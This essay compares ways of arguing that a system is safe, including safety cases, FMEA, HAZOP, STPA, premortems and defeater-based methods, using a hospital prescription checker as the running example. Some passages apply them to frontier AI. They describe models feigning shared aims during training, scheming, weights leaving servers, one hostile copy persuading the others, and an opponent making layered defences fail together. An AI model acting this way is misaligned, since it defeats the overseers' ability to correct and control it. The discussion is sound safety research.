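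Amber imagines attacks and blocks them one at a time, which Coral calls "ordinary paranoia." The deeper skill is to guard against mistakes in one's own reasoning by resting safety on a short argument with few assumptions. *Security Mindset*, a later summary, explains that this is preferable because a designer could otherwise go on finding and patching flaws forever. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to AI. Someone told him that an AI system was unlikely to improve enough overnight to be dangerous. He replied that safety should not depend on that guess, and that the system should suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a programmer approves.

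The few assumptions may be wrong, and Yudkowsky concedes that two true assumptions are better than one false one. In his example of this danger, Coral breaks down the claim "nobody can guess the password" into plainer ones: every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, or roughly 10¹⁵ equally likely possibilities; the system rejects attempts less than a second apart; and the attacker uses fewer than 300,000 connections and gives up within a month. The attacker can then make fewer than a trillion guesses, so the chance of success is below 1 in 1,000.

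But an attacker who has copied the file of hashes can test guesses on another computer, where the one-second limit doesn't apply. With a fast hash function and a billion guesses a second, trying all 10¹⁵ possibilities takes less than two weeks. Coral had introduced hashing because somebody might read that file, but the short argument omits this attack. Writing down the assumptions makes the omission easier to find, but someone still has to ask how an attacker would get in.

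Enumeration can also be short, because a team can list the states it wants to prevent without listing every cause. In the example of the tank that bursts when its pump keeps running, a relief valve would open at high pressure whether the relay, the switch or the timer had failed. Clymer and colleagues similarly divide "no catastrophe" into outcomes to prevent, such as the system's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leaving the developer's server. Yudkowsky's rule about suspension also blocks a harmful state whatever its cause. Each such barrier needs its own argument, since a valve can stick and an AI system might improve in a way that its developers don't measure.

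### Safety techniques that fail together

Coral wants one main defence that works, with others behind it. AI developers have no such defence, so they combine several imperfect ones and hope that they don't all fail at once. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) shows how much the benefit of combining them depends on whether they fail independently. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time will all fail only once in 10 billion times if they are independent. If they always fail under the same conditions, they will all fail one time in ten, which is no better than using one of them. Amber's seven keys are also prone to failing under the same conditions.

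Dung and Mai then judge seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models: learning from human ratings, learning from another AI system's ratings, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

- the model's capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps;
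- the model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims;
- training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model behave badly in general;
- judging an answer is about as hard as producing one;
- the model generalises from its safety training in a dangerous way.

Other combinations look better, such as debate with representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering adjusts the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai judge that dangerous generalisation is the only condition under which both techniques clearly fail. In their assessment, every other technique also fails under that condition except Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. They therefore recommend research on combining debate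 with representation engineering, although they say it is still unclear whether debate works in practice.

These are Dung and Mai's own judgements, which they call exploratory, rather than experimental results. Their table is also inconsistent with their text in places. In iterated amplification, for example, a person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems and trains a stronger one on the results. Dung and Mai mark this technique in the table as resistant to deception and collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. The marks also show only that two techniques share a weakness, so a developer can't use them to estimate how often both would fail at once.

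A critic on an AI safety forum objected that correlations don't matter when the opponent is intelligent, because it can cause failures to coincide that never would by chance. This is a good objection to the figure of one in 10 billion, which treats failures as random events. It is a weaker objection to the table, because an intelligent opponent still has to get through every layer. A weakness common to all the layers makes that much easier, so developers have reason to find and remove such weaknesses first. Some of the seven conditions can also arise without an opponent. For example, developers may be unwilling to accept a weaker or more expensive product for the sake of safety.

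### Whether developers will make the argument

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if very powerful AI arrives within about four years. To make such a case, a company would need computer security good enough to stop the most capable attackers, and strong evidence that its models are not scheming, or secretly working against their developers. Greenblatt expected companies to have neither in time. He also doubted that a company that could not make the case would slow down on its own.

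Experts disagree about whether safety cases deserve priority, and several prominent ones would put other work first. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, thinks the field spends too much effort on scenarios in which developers accept costly precautions. Clymer believes companies could already give high assurance against some kinds of misuse, but doesn't expect them to give such assurance about vastly superhuman systems for at least five years. In the near term, Clymer prefers "risk reports", in which companies publish the dangers they have observed, because these take less work and are more politically acceptable. An anonymous expert argued instead that because developers want to release systems that may be dangerous, they should have to argue that doing so is safe.

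Clymer expects safety cases to help mostly by making the people who write them think more clearly. While working on safety cases, Clymer began to worry about faults too rare to appear in testing but common enough to occur in use. For example, one copy of a model might turn hostile and then persuade the others with the same reasoning that had persuaded it. One possible remedy is to use different models that are unlikely to share the same fault. This is one person's account, but it is an example of someone discovering a possible failure by trying to argue for safety.

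Greenblatt expects the opposite effect. He thinks writing a safety case encourages researchers to look for reasons why a model is safe, and that they should concentrate on gathering evidence, including evidence of danger. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to gather evidence about risk. In their sample case for a frontier model, they start from two hazardous events, deceptive behaviour by the model and help with weapons of mass destruction, and then argue that the developer has controlled each one.

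## The case for starting from the ways it can fail

Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at MIT, has long made the same complaint as Greenblatt about safety cases in other industries. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe, and she objects to asking anyone to make that argument. *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* explains that people can always find an argument and some evidence that a system is safe, whether or not it is. Those who set out to prove safety notice the evidence that supports their goal and interpret the rest to fit. She concludes that regulators should not certify a system on the basis of an argument for its safety. Instead, while designers can still change the system, analysts should try to show that it is unsafe.

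The timing matters because late discoveries encourage small repairs. Leveson and Thomas (2023), in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems*, observe that many companies validate a system only after building it. Major changes are expensive by then, so a company has a strong incentive to find a minor patch that it can argue is "safe enough". If the hospital discovers the problem of old weights after installing the prescription checker, it might just add a warning to the training manual. If it had discovered the problem earlier, it could have required the checker to reject any weight more than a month old.

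Leveson also distrusts a record of success, and *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) applies this to hospitals. Giving a patient the wrong medicine is a hazard even though it often does no harm, and studying the harmless cases will not reveal why staff made the mistake. The risk stays the same when time passes without an accident, but people believe it has fallen, and it may rise if they become overconfident. The trial in line 3 of the hospital's narrative has a similar weakness, because it could include only errors that somebody had already noticed.

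Defenders of safety cases accept part of this criticism. Hawkins agrees that a good safety case must also examine why the system may be unsafe. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, accepts that confirmation bias is a danger but thinks a strong regulator can correct for it. Wilkinson worked for the British offshore regulator in the decade after Piper Alpha. He says Britain and Australia put so much emphasis on rigorous challenge because of this bias, and that Leveson's paper pays too little attention to the regulator. He also quotes a 2003 literature review that found good support for the claim that offshore safety cases had improved the search for hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations in such a structured way before. That benefit came from having to look for hazards, so Leveson could accept it and still object to certifying a platform based on an argument.

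Someone whose job is to find danger can also be biased, and may report hazards too remote to matter. In the hospital, every unnecessary precaution takes up a pharmacist's time. Still, a colleague can reject an exaggerated hazard on a list, but can't review one that the analyst never wrote down.

Without a procedure, people tend to list the failures they remember. A fault tree is one procedure, and it works back from a single harm. Others start from the system's parts, steps, or commands, or from the assumption that it has failed. Each starting point makes some failures easy to find and leaves others out.

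### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer lists the system's components and writes down every way in which each one could fail. Engineers call these ways failure modes. A valve, for example, can stick open or stick shut. For each mode, the engineer records the effect on the rest of the system and rates its severity. Many teams also rate how often the failure is likely to occur and how hard it is to notice, and then propose a remedy. Two rows for the prescription checker might look like this:

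| Component | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the record system | Drops without warning | No flag appears, the pharmacist takes this as approval, and an overdose can reach the patient | High | Show "not checked" on the screen |
| Pharmacist's screen | Shows the same flag twice | The pharmacist loses a few seconds | Low | Remove duplicates in the next update |

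FMEA is good at finding single failures in equipment because every part gets a row, even if it seems uninteresting. The relay that students left out of their fault tree for the bursting tank would have had one. FMEA also works forward from each failure to its effects, so the analyst doesn't have to choose one harm in advance and can record a delayed antibiotic as well as an overdose.

FMEA misses harm that occurs when no part is broken. Two products containing paracetamol can add up to an overdose while the record, the table of limits and the screen all work as designed, so the FMEA table would have no row for it. The old weight is missing for the same reason, unless the analyst counts each entry in the record as a component.

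The analyst also considers the rows one at a time. The duplicate flag looks harmless in the table, but a pharmacist who sees many duplicates gets used to dismissing flags and may dismiss one that matters. FMEA also produces rows that have nothing to do with safety, because it includes failures that make a system unreliable without making it unsafe (Leveson, *Safety Analysis in Early Concept Development and Requirements Generation*). A variant called FMECA (the C stands for "criticality") reduces this problem by covering only the failures that can lead to a critical loss (Leveson and Thomas, 2018, *STPA Handbook*).

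The analyst must also decide how finely to divide the system. Vesely and colleagues give the example of a telephone, which could be broken down into its screws or even its atoms. If the aim is to calculate a probability, they recommend stopping at parts with available failure data. This advice is hard to apply to the checker's AI model. Treated as one part, the model has the failure mode "gives a wrong answer", which doesn't explain anything. Its smaller parts are a huge number of numerical parameters, none of which has a failure mode that an engineer could look up.

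### Hazard and operability studies

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1960s for plants in which fluids flow through pipes and vessels. A team that includes designers and operators of the process divides it into sections and writes down what should happen in each. The team then combines each intention with a set of guide words, usually "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than", plus "early" and "late" where timing matters. For every combination that makes sense, the team discusses what could cause the deviation, what would follow, which safeguards already exist and what to change.

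Line 2 of the hospital's narrative states that the checker receives the drug, the dose, and the patient's age, weight and kidney function from the record. Applying some of the guide words to this line could give:

- "No": the record contains no weight for a patient who arrived unconscious, so the checker assumes an average adult.
- "More": a nurse enters 150 pounds as 150 kilograms. The patient really weighs 68 kilograms, so a limit based on weight is more than twice as high as it should be.
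- "As well as": the chart includes a second product that contains paracetamol.
- "Part of": the record lists the drugs that the ward has given but leaves out those the patient took at home.
- "Other than": the doctor has opened another patient's record.
- "Early": the ward staff weighed the patient two years ago.

The team finds both the paracetamol and the old weight this way, although no part is broken in either case. It also finds the prescription under the wrong patient's name, which was missing from the hospital's first list of failures. But the guide words only prompt people. "Early" leads to the old weight only if someone in the room knows that wards don't weigh every patient on admission, so the findings depend heavily on who attends.

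A HAZOP looks for deviations from a well-defined intended process, so the team needs a success narrative before it can start. The team will then tend to overlook whatever the narrative leaves out. The hospital's five lines don't mention the pharmacists' own check of unflagged prescriptions, so the team has no step for that check to apply "no" or "less" to.

The intention may also be too vague. Line 3 requires the checker to flag any dose outside the limits, and it could do exactly that while producing hundreds of flags a day. Reviewers can use "more" to identify this as a problem only if the hospital has decided how many flags a pharmacist can handle.

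Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, rejected HAZOP for a study of AI coding agents inside a frontier AI company because it assumes well-defined steps with a clear purpose, and they were concerned with settings where something may be working against that purpose. They also rejected FMEA because it lists the failures of individual components and is less suited to risks that arise from how components interact.

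### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson thinks this weakness has become much more serious. The traditional methods date from a time when most machines were electromechanical, and engineers could reasonably assume that accidents happened because parts failed. In a system that relies on software, every part can do what its designers specified and the combination can still cause an accident.

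One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Its software was supposed to shut down the descent engines when sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, but it wasn't in the software's requirements. The software should not have been running at that stage, but the programmers had started it early to spread the load on the processor. The most likely explanation for the loss is that the software registered a false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

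Human operators can be part of the same pattern. In 2012 a Tupolev airliner landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. The thrust reversers therefore stayed locked, as they should when an aircraft is in the air. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy and increased engine power to stop sooner. The extra power drove the aircraft forward into a highway embankment.

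In their 2023 article, Leveson and Thomas say that many, if not most, software-related accidents happened while the software was operating exactly as its designers had specified. The requirements were wrong, so proving mathematically that the program meets them doesn't help, and neither does making the parts more reliable. For example, a second identical computer on the lander would have shut down the engines too. Leveson illustrates the difference between reliability and safety with a gun that works every time. It is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall, but firing it in the mall is not safe.

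The distinction also matters for an older debate about whether engineers can prevent such accidents at all. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and depend closely on one another, and that people should not build such systems if an accident would be extremely serious. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) calls this too pessimistic and points out that the only engineering remedy Perrow discussed was redundancy, which is meant for parts that fail.

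Leveson and Thomas support their claim about software with examples rather than a count, and at least one example, about an airliner's lithium-ion batteries, doesn't fit. The manufacturer had calculated that a battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. These were component failures, and the interaction came afterwards, when the malfunction also cut power to the system that should have removed the smoke.

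A fault tree can also represent most of these accidents. Vesely and colleagues already tell analysts to ask whether a component could work properly but receive a wrong signal, as happened on the lander. Someone could have drawn the right tree, but only after thinking of the false signal. Leveson's criticism is therefore strongest when it is about what the older methods prompt people to look for.

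### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to have analysts look instead for commands that would put the system into a dangerous state, whether or not anything has broken. Leveson and Thomas divide the procedure into four steps.

The analyst first names the losses that people want to prevent, such as a patient's death, and the hazards that could lead to them. Each hazard must describe the system as a whole. "The checker loses its connection" doesn't qualify, because it is a cause, and naming causes this early makes it easier to overlook others. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards, partly because gaps are harder to see in a longer list. The hospital could start with two:

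- H1: a patient receives a dose outside the safe range.
- H2: a patient receives an urgent medicine too late.

Next, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands going down and feedback going up. The hospital's managers, at the top, set staffing levels and require pharmacists to check every prescription. Below them is the pharmacist, who releases or withholds each prescription, and then the ward, which gives the drug to the patient. The pharmacist receives the patient's details from the record and flags from the checker. Drawing the diagram can be enough to reveal a flaw. Here, the managers get no feedback on whether pharmacists still check unflagged prescriptions, so the check could lapse for months before the managers noticed. No step in the HAZOP would have led the team to this problem.

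The third step is to consider four ways each command could be unsafe. The table shows them for the pharmacist's command to release a prescription.

| | Unsafe command | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The pharmacist withholds a correct dose of an urgent antibiotic | H2 |
| Given wrongly | The pharmacist releases a dose that is too high for the patient | H1 |
| Wrong time or order | The pharmacist releases an excessive dose before the checker has finished | H1 |
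| Wrong duration | The release covers a week of doses and stays in force after the patient's kidneys begin to fail | H1 |

The last row is new. The dose was correct when the pharmacist approved it, and nobody did anything wrong on that day. The analyst keeps every row, even if a safeguard exists, because STPA is a worst-case analysis. For example, the overdose in the second row stays in the table even though a nurse might notice it.

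Leveson and Thomas say that the four categories are provably complete. This is useful, but it doesn't establish that the analyst has included every command, or every situation in which releasing a prescription would be dangerous. The analysis still depends on a completeness premise, though a smaller one.

Finally, the analyst writes scenarios that explain how each unsafe command could come about. Many of these scenarios involve a wrong "process model", the controller's picture of the current state of the system. In the handbook's main example, an aircraft's automatic brakes may fail to engage after landing because the software wrongly registers that the aircraft has stopped. This can happen when the anti-skid function makes the measured wheel speed drop to zero for a moment.

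In the hospital, the pharmacist might release an overdose after reading an old weight in the record, or might take a lost connection for approval. The checker could also miss an overdose because its rule compares each paracetamol product with the limit separately. In other scenarios, a correct command has no effect. For example, the pharmacist withholds a drug, but a nurse takes it from the ward cupboard. Each scenario suggests a requirement, such as showing the date of the weight on the pharmacist's screen.

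STPA can start before anyone has designed the details, and it treats managers and staff as parts of the system. But the results depend on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. Leveson and Thomas recommend including the parts that the designers have some control over. If the hospital's analyst draws the boundary around the pharmacy, the analysis leaves out the cupboard on the ward, and the later steps are unlikely to add it.

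Vesely and colleagues raise the same problem for any analysis of a system, again using the telephone. An analyst studying why the owner can't hear the bell from another room needs to examine little more than the telephone, but one studying static on the line has to draw the boundary of the analysis much further out. They accept that a team without enough time or money has to draw the boundary closer in and expect to learn less.

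Carlucci and colleagues, whose methods included STPA, drew the boundary of their analysis around the AI company. They say other analysts with the same sources would plausibly produce different control structures and hazards. They consider this normal for methods that rely on judgement, and say the methods are meant to make those judgements open to inspection.

The diagram also leaves out purely physical relationships, such as how close two objects are or how a fire would spread. Suppose the pharmacy keeps two drugs in nearly identical boxes on the same shelf. Neither box sends commands or feedback to the other, so the diagram gives the analyst no reason to notice them.

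### Premortems

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem for teams that are about to carry out a plan. It needs no diagram or list of parts. Suppose the hospital's pharmacists, nurses, doctors and software staff meet a month before the checker goes into use. The leader asks them to imagine that a year has passed and the checker has done serious harm. Everyone spends a few minutes silently writing down why. The leader then goes round the room, taking one reason from each person at a time, until nobody has any left. The team discusses the list and revises the plan.

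One pharmacist writes that the hospital cut a post because the checker was supposed to save time. A junior doctor writes that doctors took less care over doses because they expected the checker to catch their mistakes. Someone from the software team writes that the supplier installed an update and nobody repeated the trial. The hospital could respond by protecting the post for the first year and requiring a new trial after every update. The concern about updates is reasonable. According to MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, a large percentage of major accidents follow a change in the system or in how people operate it, and companies don't always follow their own procedures for managing change.

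In a premortem, people write alone so that the first or most senior speaker doesn't set the direction for everyone else. Assuming that the plan has failed makes it easier to criticise without appearing disloyal. It may also help people think of more reasons for the failure, an effect psychologists have tested in experiments. A premortem is good at bringing out what staff already know but have had no occasion to mention, including problems with budgets and workload that are hard to assign to a component or a step. It also takes only about an hour.

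A premortem's weakness is that it has no rule for coverage. An FMEA is finished when every component has its rows, and a HAZOP when the team has applied every guide word to every step, but a premortem ends when the participants run out of ideas. If nobody from the hospital's laboratory attends, the list may omit late test results, and the other participants can't tell from reading it that anything is missing. The more systematic methods have limits too, but a reviewer can at least check whether the team covered the parts or steps it set out to cover.

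### Cost, priorities and paperwork

Systematic coverage takes a lot of time. Line 2 of the hospital's narrative contains five pieces of information, and combining them with nine guide words produces 45 questions. At five minutes per question, a team of six would need almost four hours, or more than 22 hours of staff time, for one line out of five. Leveson says that STPA requires far fewer resources than the older methods, although this is its inventor's own assessment.

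Acting on the findings also costs money. Leveson reports that an STPA of a new American missile defence system found so many ways for it to launch by accident that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of these cases, all the components were operating as intended. This result is a strong argument for doing the analysis, but a company close to releasing a product may see it as a reason to keep the search short.

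A team with a long list of failures also has to decide which to fix first. STPA doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking the results by the losses they could lead to, but in the hospital nearly all of them could lead to a patient's death. FMEA teams often multiply their ratings for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, each on a scale from 1 to 10. But this can rank a nuisance above a deadly fault. A fault that could kill someone (10) but is rare (2) and easy to notice (2) scores 40, while a nuisance (4) that is fairly common (5) and slightly harder to notice (3) scores 60.

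Leveson and Thomas doubt that anyone can work out how likely software is to behave unsafely, or how likely a person supervising it is to make a mistake. This is a fair objection to many of the numbers that teams write in such tables, but the hospital can count some of the causes on its list. An audit could show how often an out-of-date weight hides an excessive dose. Without the audit, the hospital would not know that old weights cause four times as much harm as chance misses by the checker and the pharmacist.

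A team can also complete the forms without analysing anything, by writing "pharmacist misses flag, severity high, retrain staff" in row after row. Leveson and Thomas criticise standards that tell software developers to "identify errors" without explaining how, and checklists with questions such as "are the requirements complete?" Vesely and colleagues define system analysis as a process for acquiring the information that a decision requires, and they consider this process more important than the model it produces. They also warn that experts can work hard on the wrong questions. In their example, an eminent professor pursues one fascinating problem after another and still lacks essential information when the decision is due.

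The STPA handbook makes empty entries harder to write by requiring analysts to explain what led to a failure. If the brakes don't engage because no touchdown signal arrived, the analyst must also explain why the signal didn't arrive. The wheels might have been sliding on a wet runway, for instance. A reviewer could apply the same rule to the pharmacist who misses a flag. If the pharmacist had dismissed a hundred false alarms that day, retraining is unlikely to help, and the hospital needs to reduce the number of flags.

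## Combining the two by arguing against the safety case

Leveson wants a search for failures to replace the argument for safety. Other engineers would keep the argument but make the search part of it. Under their approach, people write down specific reasons to doubt the safety case, called defeaters, and attach each one to the claim, piece of evidence or inference it threatens. Nobody relies on the case's conclusion until its authors have dealt with every defeater.

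### Eliminative argumentation

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed the best-known version, eliminative argumentation, in the early 2010s. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) traces the idea to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that people could establish a scientific theory by refuting every reason why it might be false. Similarly, the writer of a safety case adds each reason to doubt a safety claim to the diagram, usually as a phrase that begins with "unless", and looks for evidence that rules it out. Confidence in the claim grows as the writer eliminates the doubts.

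*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three kinds of defeater, which differ in what they challenge. The examples are from the hospital's prescription checker.

| Kind | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A claim | The checker flags every overdose, unless the patient receives it as two products that both contain paracetamol |
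| Undermining | Evidence | The trial shows how well the checker performs, unless the supplier has updated the software since |
| Undercutting | An inference | Pharmacists correct every flagged error, so the ward is safe, unless they have stopped checking prescriptions that have no flag |

Undercutting defeaters are especially useful against a success narrative, in which every line can be true although the lines together are not enough.

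### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield of Adelard and John Rushby of SRI International, an American research institute, made defeaters part of a broader method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Whoever writes the safety case builds a positive argument in the usual way, and anyone who doubts part of it attaches a defeater there. The doubt can be as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Bloomfield and colleagues explain that while a doubt is open, the claim it affects and every claim that depends on it, including the top one, count as unsupported, so the case is incomplete.

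Suppose a nurse doubts that the weights in the hospital's records are current. The hospital could refute the doubt by showing that wards weigh every patient on admission. If the doubt is justified, the hospital could change the checker so that it rejects any weight more than a month old. It could also accept the doubt as a residual risk, but only if the risk is small. Old weights caused four-fifths of the harm in the earlier calculation, so it would have to change the checker. The doubt can stay in the file as a comment, so that an engineer with the same worry five years later can see what the hospital did about it.

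Bloomfield and colleagues classify each claim as true, false or unsupported. If a supporting claim turns out to be false, the claim above it normally becomes unsupported rather than false. If A implies B and A is false, B may still be true. The pharmacists might ignore every flag, for example, and patients could still be safe because a ward nurse catches the errors.

Assurance 2.0 also requires authors to consider whether their evidence would look different if the claim were false. One measure of this, named after the statistician I. J. Good, is

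log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)],

where E is the evidence and C is the claim. The claim might be that the checker catches nearly all dangerous doses, and the evidence that it flagged nearly every known error in the trial. Suppose this result had a 95% chance of occurring if the claim is true, and a 90% chance if the checker misses overdoses hidden by old weights, because few of the known errors were of that kind. The ratio is 1.06 and its natural logarithm is only about 0.05, so the trial barely distinguishes the two possibilities. If the hospital weighed every patient again for a new trial, the chances might be 95% and 5%. The logarithm would then be about 2.9, and a good result would be strong evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues don't insist on the numbers, since the comparison is useful even if people make it informally.

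The work is finished when confidence in the safety case is "indefeasible", which *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) defines as having considered everything that can go wrong so thoroughly that no new information could change the assessment. Nobody can prove that about future information, so the people who write and review the case have to judge that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

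### Why counting eliminated doubts is a poor measure

Even if confidence grows as doubts disappear, the percentage of doubts eliminated is a poor measure of it. A hospital that had eliminated nine doubts out of ten would score 90%, but if the remaining doubt were about old weights, most of the harm would still be there. The hospital could also raise its score by splitting an easy doubt into five. A team that thought of only three doubts and eliminated them all would score 100%, higher than a more thorough team that eliminated 18 out of 20.

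A company that wants approval has an incentive to exploit this. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "defeater hacking" for omitting, misclassifying or selecting defeaters to make a case look robust.

A count also can't do the work of a probability. Rushby gives a formula for the chance that a system fails on a given use:

P(failure) = P(failure if the system has a fault) × (1 − P(no fault)).

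If engineers are 90% confident that a system has no faults, and testing shows that a faulty one would fail at most once in 100 uses, the chance of failure on a given use is at most 1 in 1,000. Resolving nine out of ten doubts about the system doesn't justify the 90% figure, because the count doesn't show how likely the tenth doubt is to be right or how many doubts nobody has raised.

Using probabilities throughout is also difficult. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to part of a template for arguing that an AI model is unable to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, but 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each one, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. Adding the doubts instead of multiplying the probabilities gives nearly the same answer, because seven doubts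 of 0.7% come to about 5%. Barrett and colleagues think such confidence would be very hard to achieve for judgements about the future, and they expect a complete safety case to be harder still. Several independent arguments for the same claim might help. The researchers also found that trying to estimate the numbers can improve a case even if the numbers are not credible.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that engineers often settle for judging that a doubt is no longer significant, and it describes the "calculus of confidence" as a research topic. Diemert, Shortt and Weber began the study in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) because little was known about how practitioners use the many published methods.

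### Counter-cases and risk cases

A reviewer who raises doubts about a safety case one at a time works within the structure its author chose. Users of Assurance 2.0 can also write a counter-case, a structured argument that the system is not safe or that its safety case does not hold. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) presents counter-claims and counter-cases as a way to search for defeaters and reduce confirmation bias.

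For the hospital, a counter-case might start from the claim that the checker will leave patients worse off. Its author could argue that pharmacists will rely on the flags and stop making their own check, and that doctors will take less care because they expect the checker to catch their mistakes. The earlier figures allow a rough test. Without the checker, the pharmacist lets through about 5.2% of wrong prescriptions. If pharmacists rely entirely on the checker, about 1.2% get through. Doctors would have to make more than four times as many errors before patients were worse off, so the counter-case probably fails. It still exposes a weak assumption in the safety case, because 1.2% is nearly five times the 1 in 400 that the hospital expected. The safety case can no longer use that figure unless the hospital makes sure that pharmacists keep making their own check.

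Clymer and colleagues propose that a separate party write a "risk case", arguing that an AI system is dangerous, whereas the operator would still write Haddon-Cave's "Risk Case". The difference matters because a developer has a product to release, while an outside party can focus solely on finding the danger. Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend that developers bring in outside challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws.

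Outsiders usually know less about the system than its developers do. If their risk case is weak, that may be because the system is safe, or because they lacked the time, skill or access to find the problem. A reviewer needs to know which, as they would when a red team fails to break a safeguard.

### Eliminative argumentation at CERN

*Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) contains an unusually detailed public example. It is an eliminative argument, built from public documents, for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva, from its own beams. A single beam has as much energy as an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots, and the system must remove an unstable beam within 400 microseconds to avoid damage to the machine. Three of the four engineers who wrote the argument worked for Critical Systems Labs,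 a Canadian safety consultancy. The argument took about 92 working days, and its diagram has 506 boxes, called nodes, of which 105 are defeaters.

One claim in the argument is that the protection system will pass on the loss of the "beam permit", the signal that it is safe to continue, in less than 100 microseconds. A defeater for this claim is that the loop carrying the signal could be damaged. The engineers eliminated this defeater with evidence that a damaged loop carries no valid signal, which the system treats as a request to remove the beam.

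Other defeaters revealed connections between parts of the system. The engineers had claimed that a set of absorbers could safely take stray particles, which is true if the beam has its normal density. The absorbers don't control the density, so the engineers had to look for support in another branch of the argument, which covers the beam monitors. They found six such links between branches, all by working on defeaters.

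Three senior CERN experts then reviewed the argument. They confirmed ten relevant defeaters that the public documents had not covered in detail, although CERN may already have known about them. Viger and colleagues calculate that the team identified 102 of 108 relevant defeaters, or 94%. Of the other six, the team had dismissed two as irrelevant and written three as claims rather than doubts. The last was new and concerned whether the monitors might process the beam's energy incorrectly, a part of the argument that the team had not explored.

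The 94% is less impressive than it looks because the total of 108 includes only what the team found and what the CERN experts added while reviewing the team's work. A danger that both groups missed would not lower the score.

Simon Diemert and Jeff Joyce, also of Critical Systems Labs, had earlier used eliminative argumentation on four automotive systems, two rail systems and one industrial controller, in arguments of 14 to 513 nodes. According to Viger and colleagues, Diemert and Joyce reported that the method increased confidence and helped independent assessors. This is useful testimony, but they presented their lessons informally and did not publish the full arguments. Their company also sells software for building such arguments.

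### Using AI to raise doubts

Thinking of defeaters takes time and experience, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. Torin Viger of the University of Toronto argues that this is safer than using a model to write the safety case. In his example, an engineer asks a model whether a car's automated braking works at night and is told that infrared sensors make it safe, but the car has no infrared sensors. An invented fact like this creates false confidence when it supports a claim, whereas the main harm from an invented defeater is that an engineer wastes time on it.

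Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, evaluated 171 AI-generated defeaters for two industrial safety cases: the CERN case and a 317-node case for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. The cases' developers confirmed 25% of the defeaters as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument. Viger (2025), in a talk of the same title, added that about 52% were concrete about what was wrong, where and why, and that only about 5% were beyond repair.

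In a separate trial, eight practitioners used the tool while developing safety cases and added about 32% of its suggestions. About 23% of the defeaters came only from the people and about 30% only from the AI. The practitioners found the tool most useful as a check after their own first attempt. But an engineer who has to reject about two suggestions in three may start to dismiss good ones.

How good a generated doubt looks also depends on who reads it. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed the marks that two reviewers had given these defeaters. Each reviewer marked the "what", "where" and "why" of every defeater from 0 (missing or unacceptable) to 2 (specific and reasonable). Rohlinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

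κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. On the "why" of the cruise control defeaters, the reviewers gave the same mark in 42 cases out of 75, or 56%. Both gave so many high marks that chance alone would produce 57%, so kappa was slightly negative, at −0.02. The highest kappa was 0.44, for "where" in the same case, and the CERN figures were between 0.15 and 0.33.

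These marks are for how well each defeater is expressed, so the reviewers may have agreed more about which doubts were real. But their disagreement makes the 52% figure less reliable. Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to mark more consistently, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the program was consistent partly by giving high marks to nearly everything. It gave the top mark for "what" to 47 of 50 CERN defeaters that had divided the reviewers.

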